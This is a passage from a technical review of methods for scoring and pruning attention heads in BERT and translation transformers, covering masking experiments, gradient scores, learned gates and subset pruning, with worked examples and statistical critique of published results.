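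Other recent work does not settle which rule to use. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) defines rules for 47 basic operations, such as addition and matrix multiplication, so that researchers don't have to write new code for every architecture. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) points out that earlier methods ignore the relevance of a token's position. BERT adds position vectors before the first layer, so this omission affects the scores of input words but not those of heads. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) applies relevance propagation to models that process both images and text, again letting relevance pass unchanged through layer normalisation.

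### Relevance is not the effect of removal

Relevance scores, like the parts that DecompX assigns to words, are shares of the prediction the model made. They don't show what the model would have predicted without a given head. You and colleagues illustrate the difference with the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, using the rule that splits each product equally between its factors. If the network first multiplies 2 by 3, the three numbers get relevances of 6, 6 and 12. If it first multiplies 3 by 4, they get 12, 6 and 6. The function is the same in both cases, and setting any one of the numbers to zero lowers the result by 24.

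The opposite error occurs when heads are redundant. Suppose two heads each contribute 3 to a sum, and the next function caps the sum at 3. The output is 3, and relevance propagation gives each head 1.5. Masking either head changes nothing, because the other still supplies 3, but masking both removes the whole output. Ali and colleagues' rules also treat the later attention weights and normalisation divisors as constant, although masking a head would change them.

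*RelP* (2025) tested how well relevance scores predict the effect of an intervention by comparing them with activation patching, which replaces part of a model's internal activity with activity from a different input and records how the output changes. Across eight decoders from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen2 and Gemma 2 families, relevance approximated the patching results better than a gradient-based method did. The improvement was clearest for the residual stream and the outputs of the feed-forward blocks, so it is weaker evidence for using relevance to rank attention heads.

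## Removing heads one at a time and scoring them by gradient

Michel and colleagues measured the effect of removal directly, by masking heads in two trained models.

One model was BERT-base, fine-tuned on MNLI and tested on the 9,815 sentence pairs of the matched validation set. The other was a large English–French translation model with 18 attention layers of 16 heads each, or 288 heads in total. In the six encoder layers, English words attend to one another, as words do in BERT. The decoder has six layers in which French words attend to earlier French words and six in which they attend to the English sentence.

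### One head at a time

In the translation encoder, masking a single head made a statistically significant difference for only 8 of the 96 heads, and half of those 8 changes improved the translations. The intact model scored 36.05 BLEU, and masking one head lowered the score by at most 0.53 and raised it by at most 0.24. Michel and colleagues used a significance threshold of p < 0.01, so about one of the 96 tests would pass by chance. Most of the eight effects are probably real, though small.

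Masking raised the score, even if only slightly, for 71 of the 96 heads. It is unlikely that three quarters of the heads harm the model's performance. All 96 comparisons use the same score for the intact model, so if that score was slightly low by chance on these sentences, almost any change to the model would look like an improvement.

In BERT, too, most of the 144 heads could be removed one at a time with little change in MNLI accuracy, and removing some of them raised it. To see whether the same heads matter on other text, Michel and colleagues repeated the test on MNLI's mismatched set and, for the translation model, on Reddit comments. For each model, the effects of removing a head on the original and new datasets had a correlation above 0.5. The researchers call the most important heads "universally" important, but each comparison involves one trained model and one task, and a correlation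 of 0.5 leaves three quarters of the variation unexplained.

### One head per layer

Michel and colleagues then masked all the heads in a layer except one, trying each head in turn as the one they kept. For each layer, the table shows the change in BERT's accuracy on MNLI, in percentage points, when they kept only the best head in that layer.

| Layer | Survivor chosen on the test data | Survivor chosen on separate data |
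|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| 2 | +0.10 | −0.02 |
| 3 | −0.14 | −0.26 |
| 4 | −0.53 | −0.53 |
| 5 | −0.29 | −0.29 |
| 6 | −0.52 | −0.52 |
| 7 | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| 8 | −0.72 | −0.72 |
| 9 | −0.96 | −0.96 |
| 10 | +0.07 | +0.07 |
| 11 | −0.19 | −0.19 |
| 12 | −0.12 | −0.15 |

None of these changes was significant at p < 0.01. The translation model depended more on having several heads, especially in the last layer that connects the French words to the English sentence. Keeping only the best head in that layer lowered the model's score by 13.56 BLEU.

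A conference reviewer called the first version of this experiment an "oracle result" because Michel and colleagues had chosen the best head by looking at the test data. In reply, they added the check shown in the right-hand column, choosing BERT's surviving heads on 5,000 training examples and testing them on the validation set. The result was identical in nine layers, and again no layer showed a significant loss. The translation model did worse on the same check, with significant losses in half of its 18 layers. The reviewer found the check "very comforting", and for BERT it does answer the objection about choosing heads on the test data. It doesn't address the reviewer's other objection, that the experiment cut heads from only one layer at a time.

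A loss that isn't significant may still be real. In layer 9, 0.96 points is about 94 sentence pairs. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, describe the standard way to compare two classifiers on the same examples, McNemar's test, which uses only the examples where one is right and the other wrong. If b is the number that only the intact model gets right and c the number that only the cut model gets right, the test computes

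χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

With b − c = 94, the result passes the p < 0.01 threshold of 6.63 if b + c is below about 1,330, which it probably is. *Entropy Meets Importance* (Choi, Son and colleagues, 2025) removed 10% of the heads of a BERT-base and reports a "stability" of 95.7% on MNLI, apparently the share of predictions that stayed the same. At that rate, only about 430 predictions would change, so layer 9 probably does benefit a little from having more than one head. Michel and colleagues used a t-test and don't say whether it compared the models example by example.

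### Scoring heads by gradient

Masking every head of BERT in turn takes 144 runs over the data, plus one for the intact model. Michel and colleagues wanted a score that covers all heads at once, with one forward and one backward pass per example. They took the gradient of the loss L with respect to each head's switch ξ, which is 1 when the head is on and 0 when it is masked, and averaged its absolute value over examples x:

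I = averageₓ |∂L/∂ξ|

The chain rule turns this into something easy to compute. Let oᵢ = ξ headᵢ be what the head adds to token i. Its derivative with respect to ξ is headᵢ, so

∂L/∂ξ = Σᵢ (∂L/∂oᵢ) · headᵢ

In the intact model ξ is 1 and oᵢ equals headᵢ. The derivative is therefore the head's output times the gradient of the loss with respect to that output, summed over all tokens. A head scores low if its output vectors are all short, or if changing them barely changes the loss.

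The derivative estimates the effect of removal by assuming that the loss changes in a straight line as the switch goes from 1 to 0:

L(ξ = 0) ≈ L(ξ = 1) − ∂L/∂ξ

Removing a head would raise the loss if its derivative is negative and lower the loss if it is positive. The table gives invented derivatives for three heads on two texts.

| Head | Text 1 | Text 2 | Plain average | Average of absolute values |
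|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.3 | −0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| B | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| C | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 | 0.2 |

Head A has a large effect on both texts, but the two effects cancel in the plain average. Michel and colleagues found the absolute value crucial for this reason. However, taking the absolute value also ranks head C, which makes both predictions worse, above head B, which improves both. The score measures how strongly the loss responds to a head, so it can't be used to identify the heads whose removal would help.

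The straight-line assumption can also fail badly. Suppose the model has two possible answers, and the right answer's logit exceeds the wrong one's by 4ξ, so this head supplies the whole lead. Removing the head raises the loss, ln(1 + e^(−4ξ)), from 0.018 to 0.693, an increase of 0.675. But the loss curve is almost flat at ξ = 1, so the score is only 0.072, about a ninth of the true effect. Hao and colleagues reduce this error by averaging gradients. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, object to gradient scores in general because they describe only the effect of small changes to the intact model, even when averaged over many inputs.

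Choi and colleagues derive an upper limit for the error. If a is a head's output before the output projection, then removing a set of heads from a layer raises the average loss by at most

Σ I + (β/2) Σ ‖a‖²

where both sums run over the removed heads, the second uses the average of ‖a‖² over examples, and β limits how fast the gradient can change. They argue that the first sum is usually much larger, which would justify ranking by I alone. In the example above, however, the first term is 0.072 and the second is 2. Their estimate of β also assumes that the layer's output projection leads straight to the logits, while in BERT feed-forward blocks and, below the top, further layers come in between.

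### Removing many heads together

Michel and colleagues used these scores to remove heads from all layers at once, starting with the lowest-scoring heads and removing another 10% at each step. They first divided each score by the square root of the sum of the squared scores in its layer. In an imaginary layer with two heads that score 3 and 4, this divisor is 5, and the scores become 0.6 and 0.8. Scores of 0.03 and 0.04 in another layer would also become 0.6 and 0.8, so the final ranking doesn't reflect how much one layer matters compared with another.

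Removing about 40% of BERT's heads (58 of 144) caused no noticeable loss of accuracy on MNLI, but removing more made accuracy fall sharply. The limit for BERT was around 50% on MRPC and 60% on SST-2, while the translation model could lose about 20% of its heads. Whether a loss was noticeable is a judgement from a chart. Choi and colleagues got less favourable results using the same score on other fine-tuned copies of BERT-base.

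| Task | Intact | 10% removed | 30% removed | 50% removed | 50% removed at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 84.6 | 84.0 | 82.3 | 78.7 | 67.3 |
| QNLI | 91.5 | 90.6 | 89.0 | 82.7 | 67.5 |
| SST-2 | 92.4 | 91.7 | 89.6 | 87.3 | 78.7 |
| MRPC (F1) | 91.4 | 90.7 | 89.4 | 86.5 | 72.5 |
| RTE | 72.6 | 71.8 | 68.6 | 62.8 | 53.8 |

On MNLI, the model had already lost 2.3 points with 30% of its heads removed, a drop that covers too many examples to be chance. Part of the difference may come from the data used to compute the scores. Choi and colleagues report using only 32 examples for their combined score, which includes the gradient score, whereas Michel and colleagues used the training data or a subset of it. Removing heads by gradient score still works far better than removing them at random, by 11 points on MNLI when half the heads are gone.

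Choi and colleagues tried to improve the score by adding a bonus for heads with concentrated attention. With half the heads removed, this raised the average over eight GLUE tasks from 79.5 to 81.4, but more than half of that gain came from one task, CoLA. On MNLI, accuracy rose only from 78.7 to 79.0. They also tuned the size of the bonus for each task and pruning level, which gave their method an advantage over the plain gradient score.

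Michel and colleagues also tried removing heads in order of the accuracy lost when each was masked alone, but this worked worse than the gradient score. One likely reason is that accuracy changes only when a prediction flips between right and wrong. Masking a single head usually flips few predictions, so the order is partly noise. The gradient score uses the loss, which changes on every example even when no prediction flips.

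Masking a head saves no time, because the program still computes the head's output before discarding it. Michel and colleagues measured BERT's speed after permanently deleting half of its heads, which left the larger feed-forward blocks unchanged. On a GTX 1080 Ti graphics card, the deletion increased speed by 17.5% in batches of 64, from 124.7 to 146.6 examples per second, but by only 1.9% with one example at a time.

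### Why accuracy falls so sharply

When Hao and colleagues kept only 14 of BERT's heads, chosen by the gradient score, accuracy on MNLI fell to about 40%. If the effects of cutting each layer separately added up, reducing every layer to its best head would lower accuracy by about 3.3 points. The 14 heads were not the best one from each layer, but that can hardly explain a gap of some 40 points between the estimate and the result.

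Duplicate heads can. Suppose heads A and B carry the same information and either one is enough. The right answer's lead over the wrong one is then 4 if at least one head is present and 0 if neither is, which a formula with two switches can express:

lead = 4(ξA + ξB − ξAξB)

| Heads present | Lead | Loss | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 4 | 0.018 | 0 | 0 |
| B only | 4 | 0.018 | – | 0.072 |
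| Neither | 0 | 0.693 | – | – |

When either of two heads can be removed without harm as long as the other remains, each has a gradient score of zero while both are present. If the heads are ranked only once, both are at the bottom of the list and are soon removed.

Backup of this kind also produces a curve that is flat at first and then steep. If any one of three heads could do each job, and heads were removed at random, the share of jobs left undone would be the cube of the share of heads removed, which is 3% with 30% of the heads gone, 22% with 60% and 51% with 80%. Removing heads from least to most important also makes the curve steeper towards the end, even if no two heads overlap.

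Michel and colleagues found that the flat part of the curve develops during training. After one or two passes through the training data, a smaller German–English model's BLEU score fell in proportion to the number of heads removed. From the tenth pass on, it could lose up to 40% of its heads and keep 85% to 90% of its score.

Larger models also show signs of backup. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers remove one layer of attention heads from a large language model, a later layer appears to take over its function. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, explain such cases without a takeover. They studied four decoders that judge statements true or false, and found that some components, mostly single neurons, work against the main signal even in the intact model. Weakening the main signal also weakens their opposition, so the model loses less than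 expected. Of the 81 components they tested, 52 did this. In GPT-2 small, on a task of completing a sentence with the right name, so did seven of the ten heads they could test. If BERT has such components, masking a head could have little effect even if no other head duplicates it.

Recomputing the scores after every removal helps with duplicates. In the example, B's score rises from 0 to 0.072 once A is gone, so B may survive the next round. In *Greedy-Gnorm*, Guo and Sheridan (2026) built a pruning method on this idea. After each removal, they compute the gradients for every remaining head's query, key and value matrices, multiply the lengths of the three gradients, and remove the head with the smallest product. They confirmed that removing one head from BERT changes the gradients in other layers too.

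With 27 of its 144 heads, their BERT still classified the sentiment of financial texts with 90.1% accuracy, down from 96.8%. (The number of heads follows from the parameter counts they publish.) They compared the method with random removal and with a fixed ranking by attention entropy, but not with a gradient ranking computed only once, so the result doesn't show how much the repeated scoring contributed.

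### Equal attention instead of removal

Kovaleva and colleagues disabled each head in turn by making it attend equally to every token, as they did with the two semantic heads. On every GLUE task they tried, disabling some heads improved the score. The largest gain from disabling a single head was 0.1 points on STS-B, a sentence similarity task, and 1.2 on MRPC. Disabling all twelve heads in the first layer raised accuracy on RTE by 3.2 points. They conclude that BERT has far more heads than it needs and can benefit from losing some.

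The gains amount to only a few validation examples. The 1.2-point gain in accuracy on MRPC is about five of 408 examples, and the 3.2-point gain on RTE is about nine of 277.

The gain on MRPC is also the largest among 144 heads. If disabling a head changed the outcome on just five examples, each equally likely to turn from wrong to right or from right to wrong, one head in 32 would gain all five by luck, or four or five of the 144. For RTE, McNemar's test would give p < 0.05 only if disabling the first layer changed whether the model was right on at most 21 examples. Disabling a whole layer could easily change more, and the first layer gave the best result of the twelve.

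Card and colleagues estimated that an improvement over the best models of 2020 had to be at least 1.62 points on MRPC's test set of 1,725 examples, or 1.23 points on RTE's of 3,000, for a statistical test to detect it 80% of the time. Scaled to the much smaller validation sets, these limits become roughly 3.3 and 4.0 points. The limits may be lower here because two versions of one model agree more often than two different models do, but the gains from removing single heads are still weak evidence that any particular head does harm.

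On MRPC and RTE, disabling a randomly chosen head raised the score on average. As with the 71 translation heads, this can be explained if the intact model scored low by chance, but not by picking the best head. On the larger MNLI and QNLI sets, Kovaleva and colleagues report that disabling a layer lowered the score by up to 0.2 points, which is about 20 examples on MNLI.

Two heads, 4-1 and 2-12, stood out as useful for both RTE and STS-B. In a sample of inputs, they gave high weights to words that occur in both sentences. Kovaleva and colleagues suggest that comparing the sentences word by word is a good strategy for these tasks.

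### What to put in a head's place

Masking and equal attention are two of several ways to disable a head. In the earlier example, the attention weights for "slept" were 0.67 for "cat", 0.24 for "slept" and 0.09 for "the". To keep the sums short, we can treat each transformed vector as a single number, with 3 for "cat", 1 for "slept" and 2 for "the".

| Method | What the head adds to "slept" | Does it still depend on the text? |
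|---|---|---|
| Intact head | 0.67 × 3 + 0.24 × 1 + 0.09 × 2 = 2.43 | Yes |
| Zero | 0 | No |
| Equal attention | (3 + 1 + 2) / 3 = 2.00 | Yes, through the words |
| Mean output | Its average over many texts, say 1.50 | No |

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output into its mean, which doesn't depend on the text, and its variation around that mean. Zero replacement removes both parts, while mean replacement removes only the variation. A head that added the same vector to every token would carry no information about the text, but zeroing it could still do great damage because later layers have adapted to that vector. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) gives this as a reason to prefer mean replacement. Keeping the mean adds almost nothing to the size of a pruned model, since it can go into the constant term that the layer already adds.

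Zero has no special meaning for the model, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out. Ahmad and colleagues put a number on how far a replacement value v departs from the normal one. They take two inputs with opposite answers. If m is the midpoint between a component's values on the two inputs and Δ is the second value minus the first, the dose is

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

The component's normal value on the first input has a dose of 1, the midpoint has a dose of 0, and the value on the second input has a dose of −1. If the two values are 5 and 3, then m = 4 and Δ = −2, and replacing the 5 with zero gives a dose of −4. Zeroing then pushes the component far past the value that goes with the opposite answer, rather than just removing the signal. If the values were 1 and −1, zero would be the midpoint and would remove the signal exactly.

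Li and Janson measured how much the choice of replacement value matters. They distinguish deletion, the loss of what the component had computed about the text, from "spoofing", where the replacement value distorts the input to later layers. To minimize spoofing, they searched for the constant that does the least damage. In GPT-2 small, on the task of completing a sentence with the right name, using this constant for the median component did 11% as much damage as using zero and 33% as much as using the component's mean output. Most of the damage from zeroing a typical component in this test therefore came from spoofing rather than deletion.

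This makes Michel and colleagues' main result more convincing. If BERT keeps its accuracy when a head's output is set to zero, a better replacement is unlikely to show that the model needed the head. Large drops are harder to interpret, since spoofing may cause part of them. But zeroing and mean replacement can lower performance by similar amounts, even for important heads. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) selected five heads of Llama-3.1-8B that support mathematics. Zeroing them lowered the score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, by 40.6 points, and mean replacement lowered it by 36.3. Zeroing five random heads lowered it by about 6 points.

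Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022) compared several replacements in encoders like BERT in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*. They kept each head's value vectors but replaced its attention map with a fixed one, the average of its maps over many texts. This would hardly change a head that always attends to the previous token. In almost all cases, they could replace half the maps in BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa without a major loss in performance. The table shows the results of replacing all 144 maps in RoBERTa-base. The last column is for finding the names of people, places and organisations in a text.

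| Attention maps | MNLI (mismatched) | SST-2 | MRPC (F1) | Names (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Average map of each head | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Fixed weights that fall with distance | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Zeros | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.57 |

Replacing attention maps with zeros or with averages gives similar results on MRPC, where always answering "yes" gives an F1 of about 0.81, but the results differ by 32 points on the names task, where a word's neighbours matter most. Even with no attention, the model scored 0.66 on MNLI, far above guessing. Hassid and colleagues froze the encoder but trained a new classifier for each kind of map. That classifier could adapt to the change by combining information from all tokens and layers, whereas Michel and colleagues tested their pruned BERT without such retraining.

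## Choosing which set of heads to keep

A ranking orders heads by how much the model's performance drops when each one is removed alone, but pruning requires a set of heads that works well together. The top-ranked heads are the best set to keep only if the drop from removing several heads equals the sum of their individual drops. This doesn't hold for duplicate heads, because the model can do without either one but not both.

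There are too many possible sets of heads to test them all. Each of BERT-base's 144 heads can be kept or removed, which gives 2¹⁴⁴ sets, or about 2.2 × 10⁴³. Even if exactly 12 heads must be kept, there are still about 10¹⁷ possible sets.

Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *A Fast Post-Training Pruning Framework for Transformers*, write the problem in a form that shows what a ranking leaves out. If ξₕ is again the switch of head h, the loss near the intact model is roughly

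L(ξ) ≈ L(intact) + ½ Σₕ Σₖ (1 − ξₕ)(1 − ξₖ) Hₕₖ

where Hₕₖ is the second derivative of the loss with respect to the two switches. The formula omits the first derivatives, on the assumption that training has brought them close to zero. If we also drop every term that involves two different heads, each head has a single score, and removing the lowest-scoring heads is the exact solution.

The dropped terms are the ones that matter for duplicate heads. In the earlier example, where either head A or head B alone keeps the loss at 0.018, the second derivatives are 0 for each head with itself and 0.072 for the pair. With the dropped terms included, the formula gives an increase in loss of 0 for removing one head and 0.072 for removing both. The true increase for removing both is 0.675, so the formula accounts for the interaction but greatly underestimates it.

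Second derivatives take a lot of computation, so Kwon and colleagues estimate them from products of first derivatives. This estimate misses exact duplicates, whose first derivatives are zero, but it is still useful in practice. Their method removes heads and feed-forward units together, then revises the choice within each layer to account for interactions. Without retraining, it cut BERT-base's arithmetic by 30% to 50% while reducing accuracy by less than 1%.

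### A random gate for every head

Voita and colleagues learn which heads to keep during training. They multiply each head's output by a gate g between 0 and 1 and adjust the gates together with the model's weights. Each gate has the same value for every sentence, unlike the gates that remove attention sinks. Ideally the training objective would add a fixed penalty for every nonzero gate, but the number of nonzero gates changes in whole steps, so it has no useful gradient.

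They adopted a solution from Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L₀ Regularization*, who used it to prune the weights and neurons of image classifiers. Each gate is a random number from a distribution called the Hard Concrete, and training adjusts the distribution. A head has one trainable number φ (log α in the original), and every batch of training data brings a new draw:

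u = a random number between 0 and 1
s = σ((ln(u / (1 − u)) + φ) / β)
s̄ = s(ζ − γ) + γ
g = min(1, max(0, s̄))

Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The third line stretches this range to run from γ, a little below 0, to ζ, a little above 1. The last line changes values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1, so many draws are exactly 0 or 1.

Louizos and colleagues used γ = −0.1, ζ = 1.1 and β = 2/3. Suppose a head has φ = 0 and the random number is 0.60. Then ln(0.60 / 0.40) is 0.405, dividing by 2/3 gives 0.608, and applying σ gives 0.648. Stretching gives 0.648 × 1.2 − 0.1 = 0.677, which is between 0 and 1 and so needs no clipping. The table shows two other draws for the same gate.

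| u | s | Stretched | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.012 | −0.086 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.648 | 0.677 | 0.677 |
| 0.90 | 0.964 | 1.057 | 1 |

The probability that a gate is not zero has a simple formula:

P(g ≠ 0) = σ(φ − β ln(−γ / ζ)) = σ(φ + 1.60)

For φ = 0 this is 83%, and for φ = −4 it is 8%. It changes smoothly with φ, so training can lower it by gradient descent. The full objective adds up these probabilities, which gives the expected number of open gates:

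objective = translation loss + λ Σₕ P(gₕ ≠ 0)

A larger λ closes more gates. The randomness also discourages half-open gates. If a gate stayed at 0.3, later layers could learn to scale the head's output back up, but they can't if the gate changes with every batch. Voita and colleagues found that after training, almost every gate was nearly certain to be open or nearly certain to be closed. They could then set each gate to 1 or 0 and use the model as an ordinary transformer with fewer heads.

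This objective can deal with duplicates. If heads A and B are open with probabilities pA and pB, and we ignore half-open gates, the expected objective is

0.018 + 0.675(1 − pA)(1 − pB) + λ(pA + pB)

With λ = 0.1, the penalized loss is 0.218 with both heads open, 0.118 with one and 0.693 with neither. Training should therefore keep exactly one of the two heads, but which one it keeps is a matter of chance.

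### Pruning translation models

Voita and colleagues added gates to trained English–Russian models and trained them further. They first gated only the encoder's 48 heads and froze the decoder so that it couldn't learn to take over the encoder's functions. The model trained on WMT data lost only 0.15 BLEU with 38 of the 48 heads removed. The model trained on subtitles lost 0.25 BLEU with four heads left, which means at least two of its six encoder layers had none.

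Michel and colleagues could remove only about 20% of the heads in their translation model without a noticeable loss in performance, but they did not train the model afterwards. Voita and colleagues kept training their encoder while removing heads, so it could adapt. Their result shows how few heads an encoder can manage with after adjustment, and an unadjusted model may need many more.

They then put gates on all the heads, including the decoder's. The table shows BLEU scores for the WMT model and for models trained from scratch with the same number of heads in each layer.

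| All heads | Encoder heads | Decoder heads | Decoder-to-encoder heads | Pruned | From scratch | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 144 | 48 | 48 | 48 | – | 29.60 | – |
| 75 | 14 | 31 | 30 | 29.62 | 29.47 | 0.15 |
| 58 | 12 | 21 | 25 | 29.36 | 28.95 | 0.41 |
| 36 | 8 | 13 | 15 | 29.06 | 28.56 | 0.50 |
| 26 | 5 | 9 | 12 | 28.90 | 28.41 | 0.49 |

With a quarter of its heads left (8, 13 and 15), the pruned model scores 29.06 and the model trained from scratch scores 28.56. Voita and colleagues suggest that heads are less likely to learn important roles when a model starts with only a few. The pruned models also had more training, since each began as a fully trained model, which could explain part of the gap.

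Pruning removed heads from the encoder first. The heads that connect the decoder to the encoder lasted longest, which makes sense because the decoder has no other access to the English sentence. BERT has only an encoder, so it may need to keep a larger share of its heads than these encoders do.

The subtitle model with 17 encoder heads still had every role that Voita and colleagues had identified: attention to neighbours, to grammatical partners and to rare words. With fewer heads, some took on two roles. Positional heads, for example, also began to follow grammatical relations. The researchers conclude that these roles are the most important ones. But the weights kept changing during pruning, so a head may have acquired its role then. The experiment is therefore better evidence about which functions a small encoder needs than about which heads the original encoder relied on.

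### Fixing the number of heads in BERT

A drawback of these gates is that λ controls the number of heads only indirectly. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2021), in *Differentiable Subset Pruning of Transformer Heads*, applied them to BERT-base on MNLI. Raising λ from 0.0009 to 0.0014 cut the number of heads from 30 to 11. In other ranges a larger λ left more heads, and no value, however small, left more than 117.

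Their own method keeps exactly K heads. Each head has a trainable score, to which the method adds random noise at every training step, giving rₕ. Picking the K highest values would block the gradient, so K rounds of softmax replace the choice:

gₕ⁽ᵏ⁾ = exp(rₕ⁽ᵏ⁾ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ⁽ᵏ⁾ / τ)
rₕ⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = rₕ⁽ᵏ⁾ + ln(1 − gₕ⁽ᵏ⁾)
gₕ = gₕ⁽¹⁾ + … + gₕ⁽ᴷ⁾

Each round distributes a total of 1 among the heads, so the gates always add up to K. The second line lowers the value of a head that has already received a large share, so that another head can receive the largest share in the next round. The temperature τ determines how evenly each round divides its total.

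Suppose three heads have values of 2, 1 and 0, and K is 2. At τ = 1 the gates are 1.12, 0.62 and 0.26, so a gate can temporarily exceed 1. At τ = 0.1 they are 1.00, 1.00 and 0.00. For BERT, Li and colleagues lowered τ from 1,000, where all gates are nearly equal, to 10⁻⁸. When they kept 12 heads, the chosen set stopped changing after 14,000 steps, and the rest of training only adjusted the weights.

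The table compares the methods by accuracy on MNLI's mismatched set. Two methods choose heads in an already fine-tuned BERT-base without changing its weights. The other two choose heads while training the weights.

| Heads left | Gradient ranking, fixed weights | Subset pruning, fixed weights | Gates, trained weights | Subset pruning, trained weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 108 | 84.2 | 82.6 | 84.4 | 84.0 |
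| 72 | 82.5 | 83.0 | 83.9 | 83.5 |
| 48 | 79.3 | 79.1 | 83.2 | 83.2 |
| 36 | 70.8 | 76.1 | 81.7 | 82.5 |
| 24 | 47.5 | 70.7 | 81.0 | 81.5 |
| 12 | 40.6 | 56.3 | 76.9 | 79.7 |
| 4 | 33.5 | 42.6 | 73.1 | 75.1 |

With fixed weights, gradient ranking matches or beats subset pruning, apart from small differences, until only about 48 heads are left. Below that, it fails much sooner than subset pruning, and at 24 heads it is 23 points behind. We would expect a ranking to fail here, since removing most of the heads is likely to remove every head that does a particular job.

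Training the weights also makes a large difference, raising subset pruning's score with 24 heads from 70.7 to 81.5. Li and colleagues conclude that Michel and colleagues greatly underestimated how many heads BERT can lose. That is true when BERT's weights can adapt, but Li and colleagues did not train the model after removing the heads that gradient ranking placed lowest. We therefore can't tell from the table how much of the 34-point gap at 24 heads comes from choosing better heads.

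With trained weights, gates and subset pruning differ by less than one point down to 24 heads. At 12 heads, subset pruning is 2.8 points ahead. Li and colleagues had to add or drop heads from the sets the gates chose so that both methods kept the same number, which may have put the gates at a slight disadvantage.

Their translation results need more caution. Gradient ranking reduced a German–English model to 11.2 BLEU after removing only 12 of its 72 heads, while subset pruning with trained weights scored 34.8. Michel and colleagues, however, removed 40% of the heads from a small German–English model and kept at least 85% of its score. Gradient ranking seems to perform worse in the newer comparison than it did originally, at least for translation.

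Pruning heads can shrink BERT by only about a quarter, because heads hold only about a quarter of its parameters. The pruned model of Li and colleagues was 24% smaller and about 33% faster, at about 80% accuracy on MNLI. To get past this limit, *Structured Pruning Learns Compact and Accurate Models* (2022) removes whole layers and hidden dimensions as well as heads, and reports speedups of more than ten times.

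### Recomputing scores after every removal

Greedy-Gnorm, a method Guo and Sheridan introduced in 2026, rescores the remaining heads after each removal. It reduced BERT's encoder from 85.05 to 62.03 million parameters, but accuracy on financial sentiment fell from 96.82% to 90.08%, so the number of errors tripled.

Guo and Sheridan's score does not depend on the correct answers, because it uses gradients of the length of the model's output vector, not of its loss. A head that makes the model more confident in wrong answers therefore still counts as important.

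The score is a product of three gradient lengths, so one small factor alone can also make it small. When a head puts nearly all its attention on the previous token, its softmax barely responds to changes in the queries and keys, and the gradients for both almost vanish. Such a head could rank near the bottom even if the model depends on the information it carries. Guo and Sheridan did not test whether this happens.

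Guo and Sheridan did not compare their method with a one-off gradient ranking, gates or subset pruning, and the studies that introduced gates and subset pruning did not use the financial task. On MNLI, Guo and Sheridan tested only ALBERT, a variant of BERT whose twelve layers share one set of weights. Removing three of its twelve shared heads lowered accuracy from 84.5% to 77.8%. Removing a shared head removes it from every layer, so this result isn't comparable with removing a quarter of BERT's heads.

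### Choosing heads that differ

Livertovsky, Somin and Singer (2026), in *Complementary Attention Head Pruning for Efficient Transformers*, tackle duplicates directly by grouping similar heads and keeping one from each group. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Resize each head's attention maps to a fixed grid, 48 by 48 cells for MNLI, and compute the mean and variance of every cell for each class of text, such as "entailment" and "contradiction".
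2. For every cell and every pair of classes, measure how far apart the two distributions are.
3. Place the heads on a map where those with similar distances are close together, and divide them into groups.
4. Keep the head with the highest gradient score in each group, and at least one head per layer.
5. Fine-tune the pruned model for three passes through the training data.

If a cell has means μ₁ and μ₂ and variances v₁ and v₂ for two classes, the distance in step 2 is

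2(1 − e⁻ᴮ), where B = (μ₁ − μ₂)² / (8(v₁ + v₂)) + ½ ln((v₁ + v₂) / (2√(v₁v₂)))

For example, if a cell averages 0.10 for one class and 0.30 for the other, each with a variance of 0.01, B is 0.25 and the distance is 0.44. A cell with the same mean and variance for both classes has a distance of 0.

This measure captures a narrow kind of diversity. A head that always attends to the previous token and one that always attends to [SEP] have very different maps, but neither map depends much on the class. Both heads would have distances near 0 in every cell, so the method could put them in the same group and discard one.

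Livertovsky and colleagues say that their method finds the right number of heads automatically, by looking for the point where extra groups stop adding much. But the user still has to choose the degree of the polynomial that smooths the curve, and this choice in effect sets how many heads are kept. On SST-5, a sentiment task with five classes, degree 2 keeps 48% of BERT-base's heads and degree 6 keeps 18%.

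They compared several methods at equal numbers of heads. PASS, one of the alternatives, trains Hard Concrete gates towards a chosen sparsity. Attribution ranking comes from Hao and colleagues. The table gives BERT-base's average accuracy over three runs on MNLI and ten on SST-5.

| Method | Weights trained during or after pruning? | MNLI, 68 heads | MNLI, 28 heads | SST-5, 69 heads | SST-5, 26 heads |
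|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complementary pruning | Yes | 83.0 | 81.8 | 52.7 | 51.0 |
| Subset pruning | Yes | 82.8 | 81.2 | 51.0 | 48.4 |
| PASS | Yes | 82.8 | 77.2 | 51.1 | 38.2 |
| Subset pruning | No | 81.0 | 72.5 | 52.5 | 38.2 |
| Attribution ranking | No | 80.1 | 63.5 | 48.6 | 38.1 |

The intact model scores 84.2 on MNLI and 53.6 on SST-5. The largest gaps are with the two methods that had no training after pruning, so these gaps are weak evidence about which heads are better. Complementary pruning beats subset pruning with trained weights by 0.2 and 0.6 points on MNLI. On BERT-large, the two tie with 46% of the heads, and subset pruning leads by 0.5 points with 15%.

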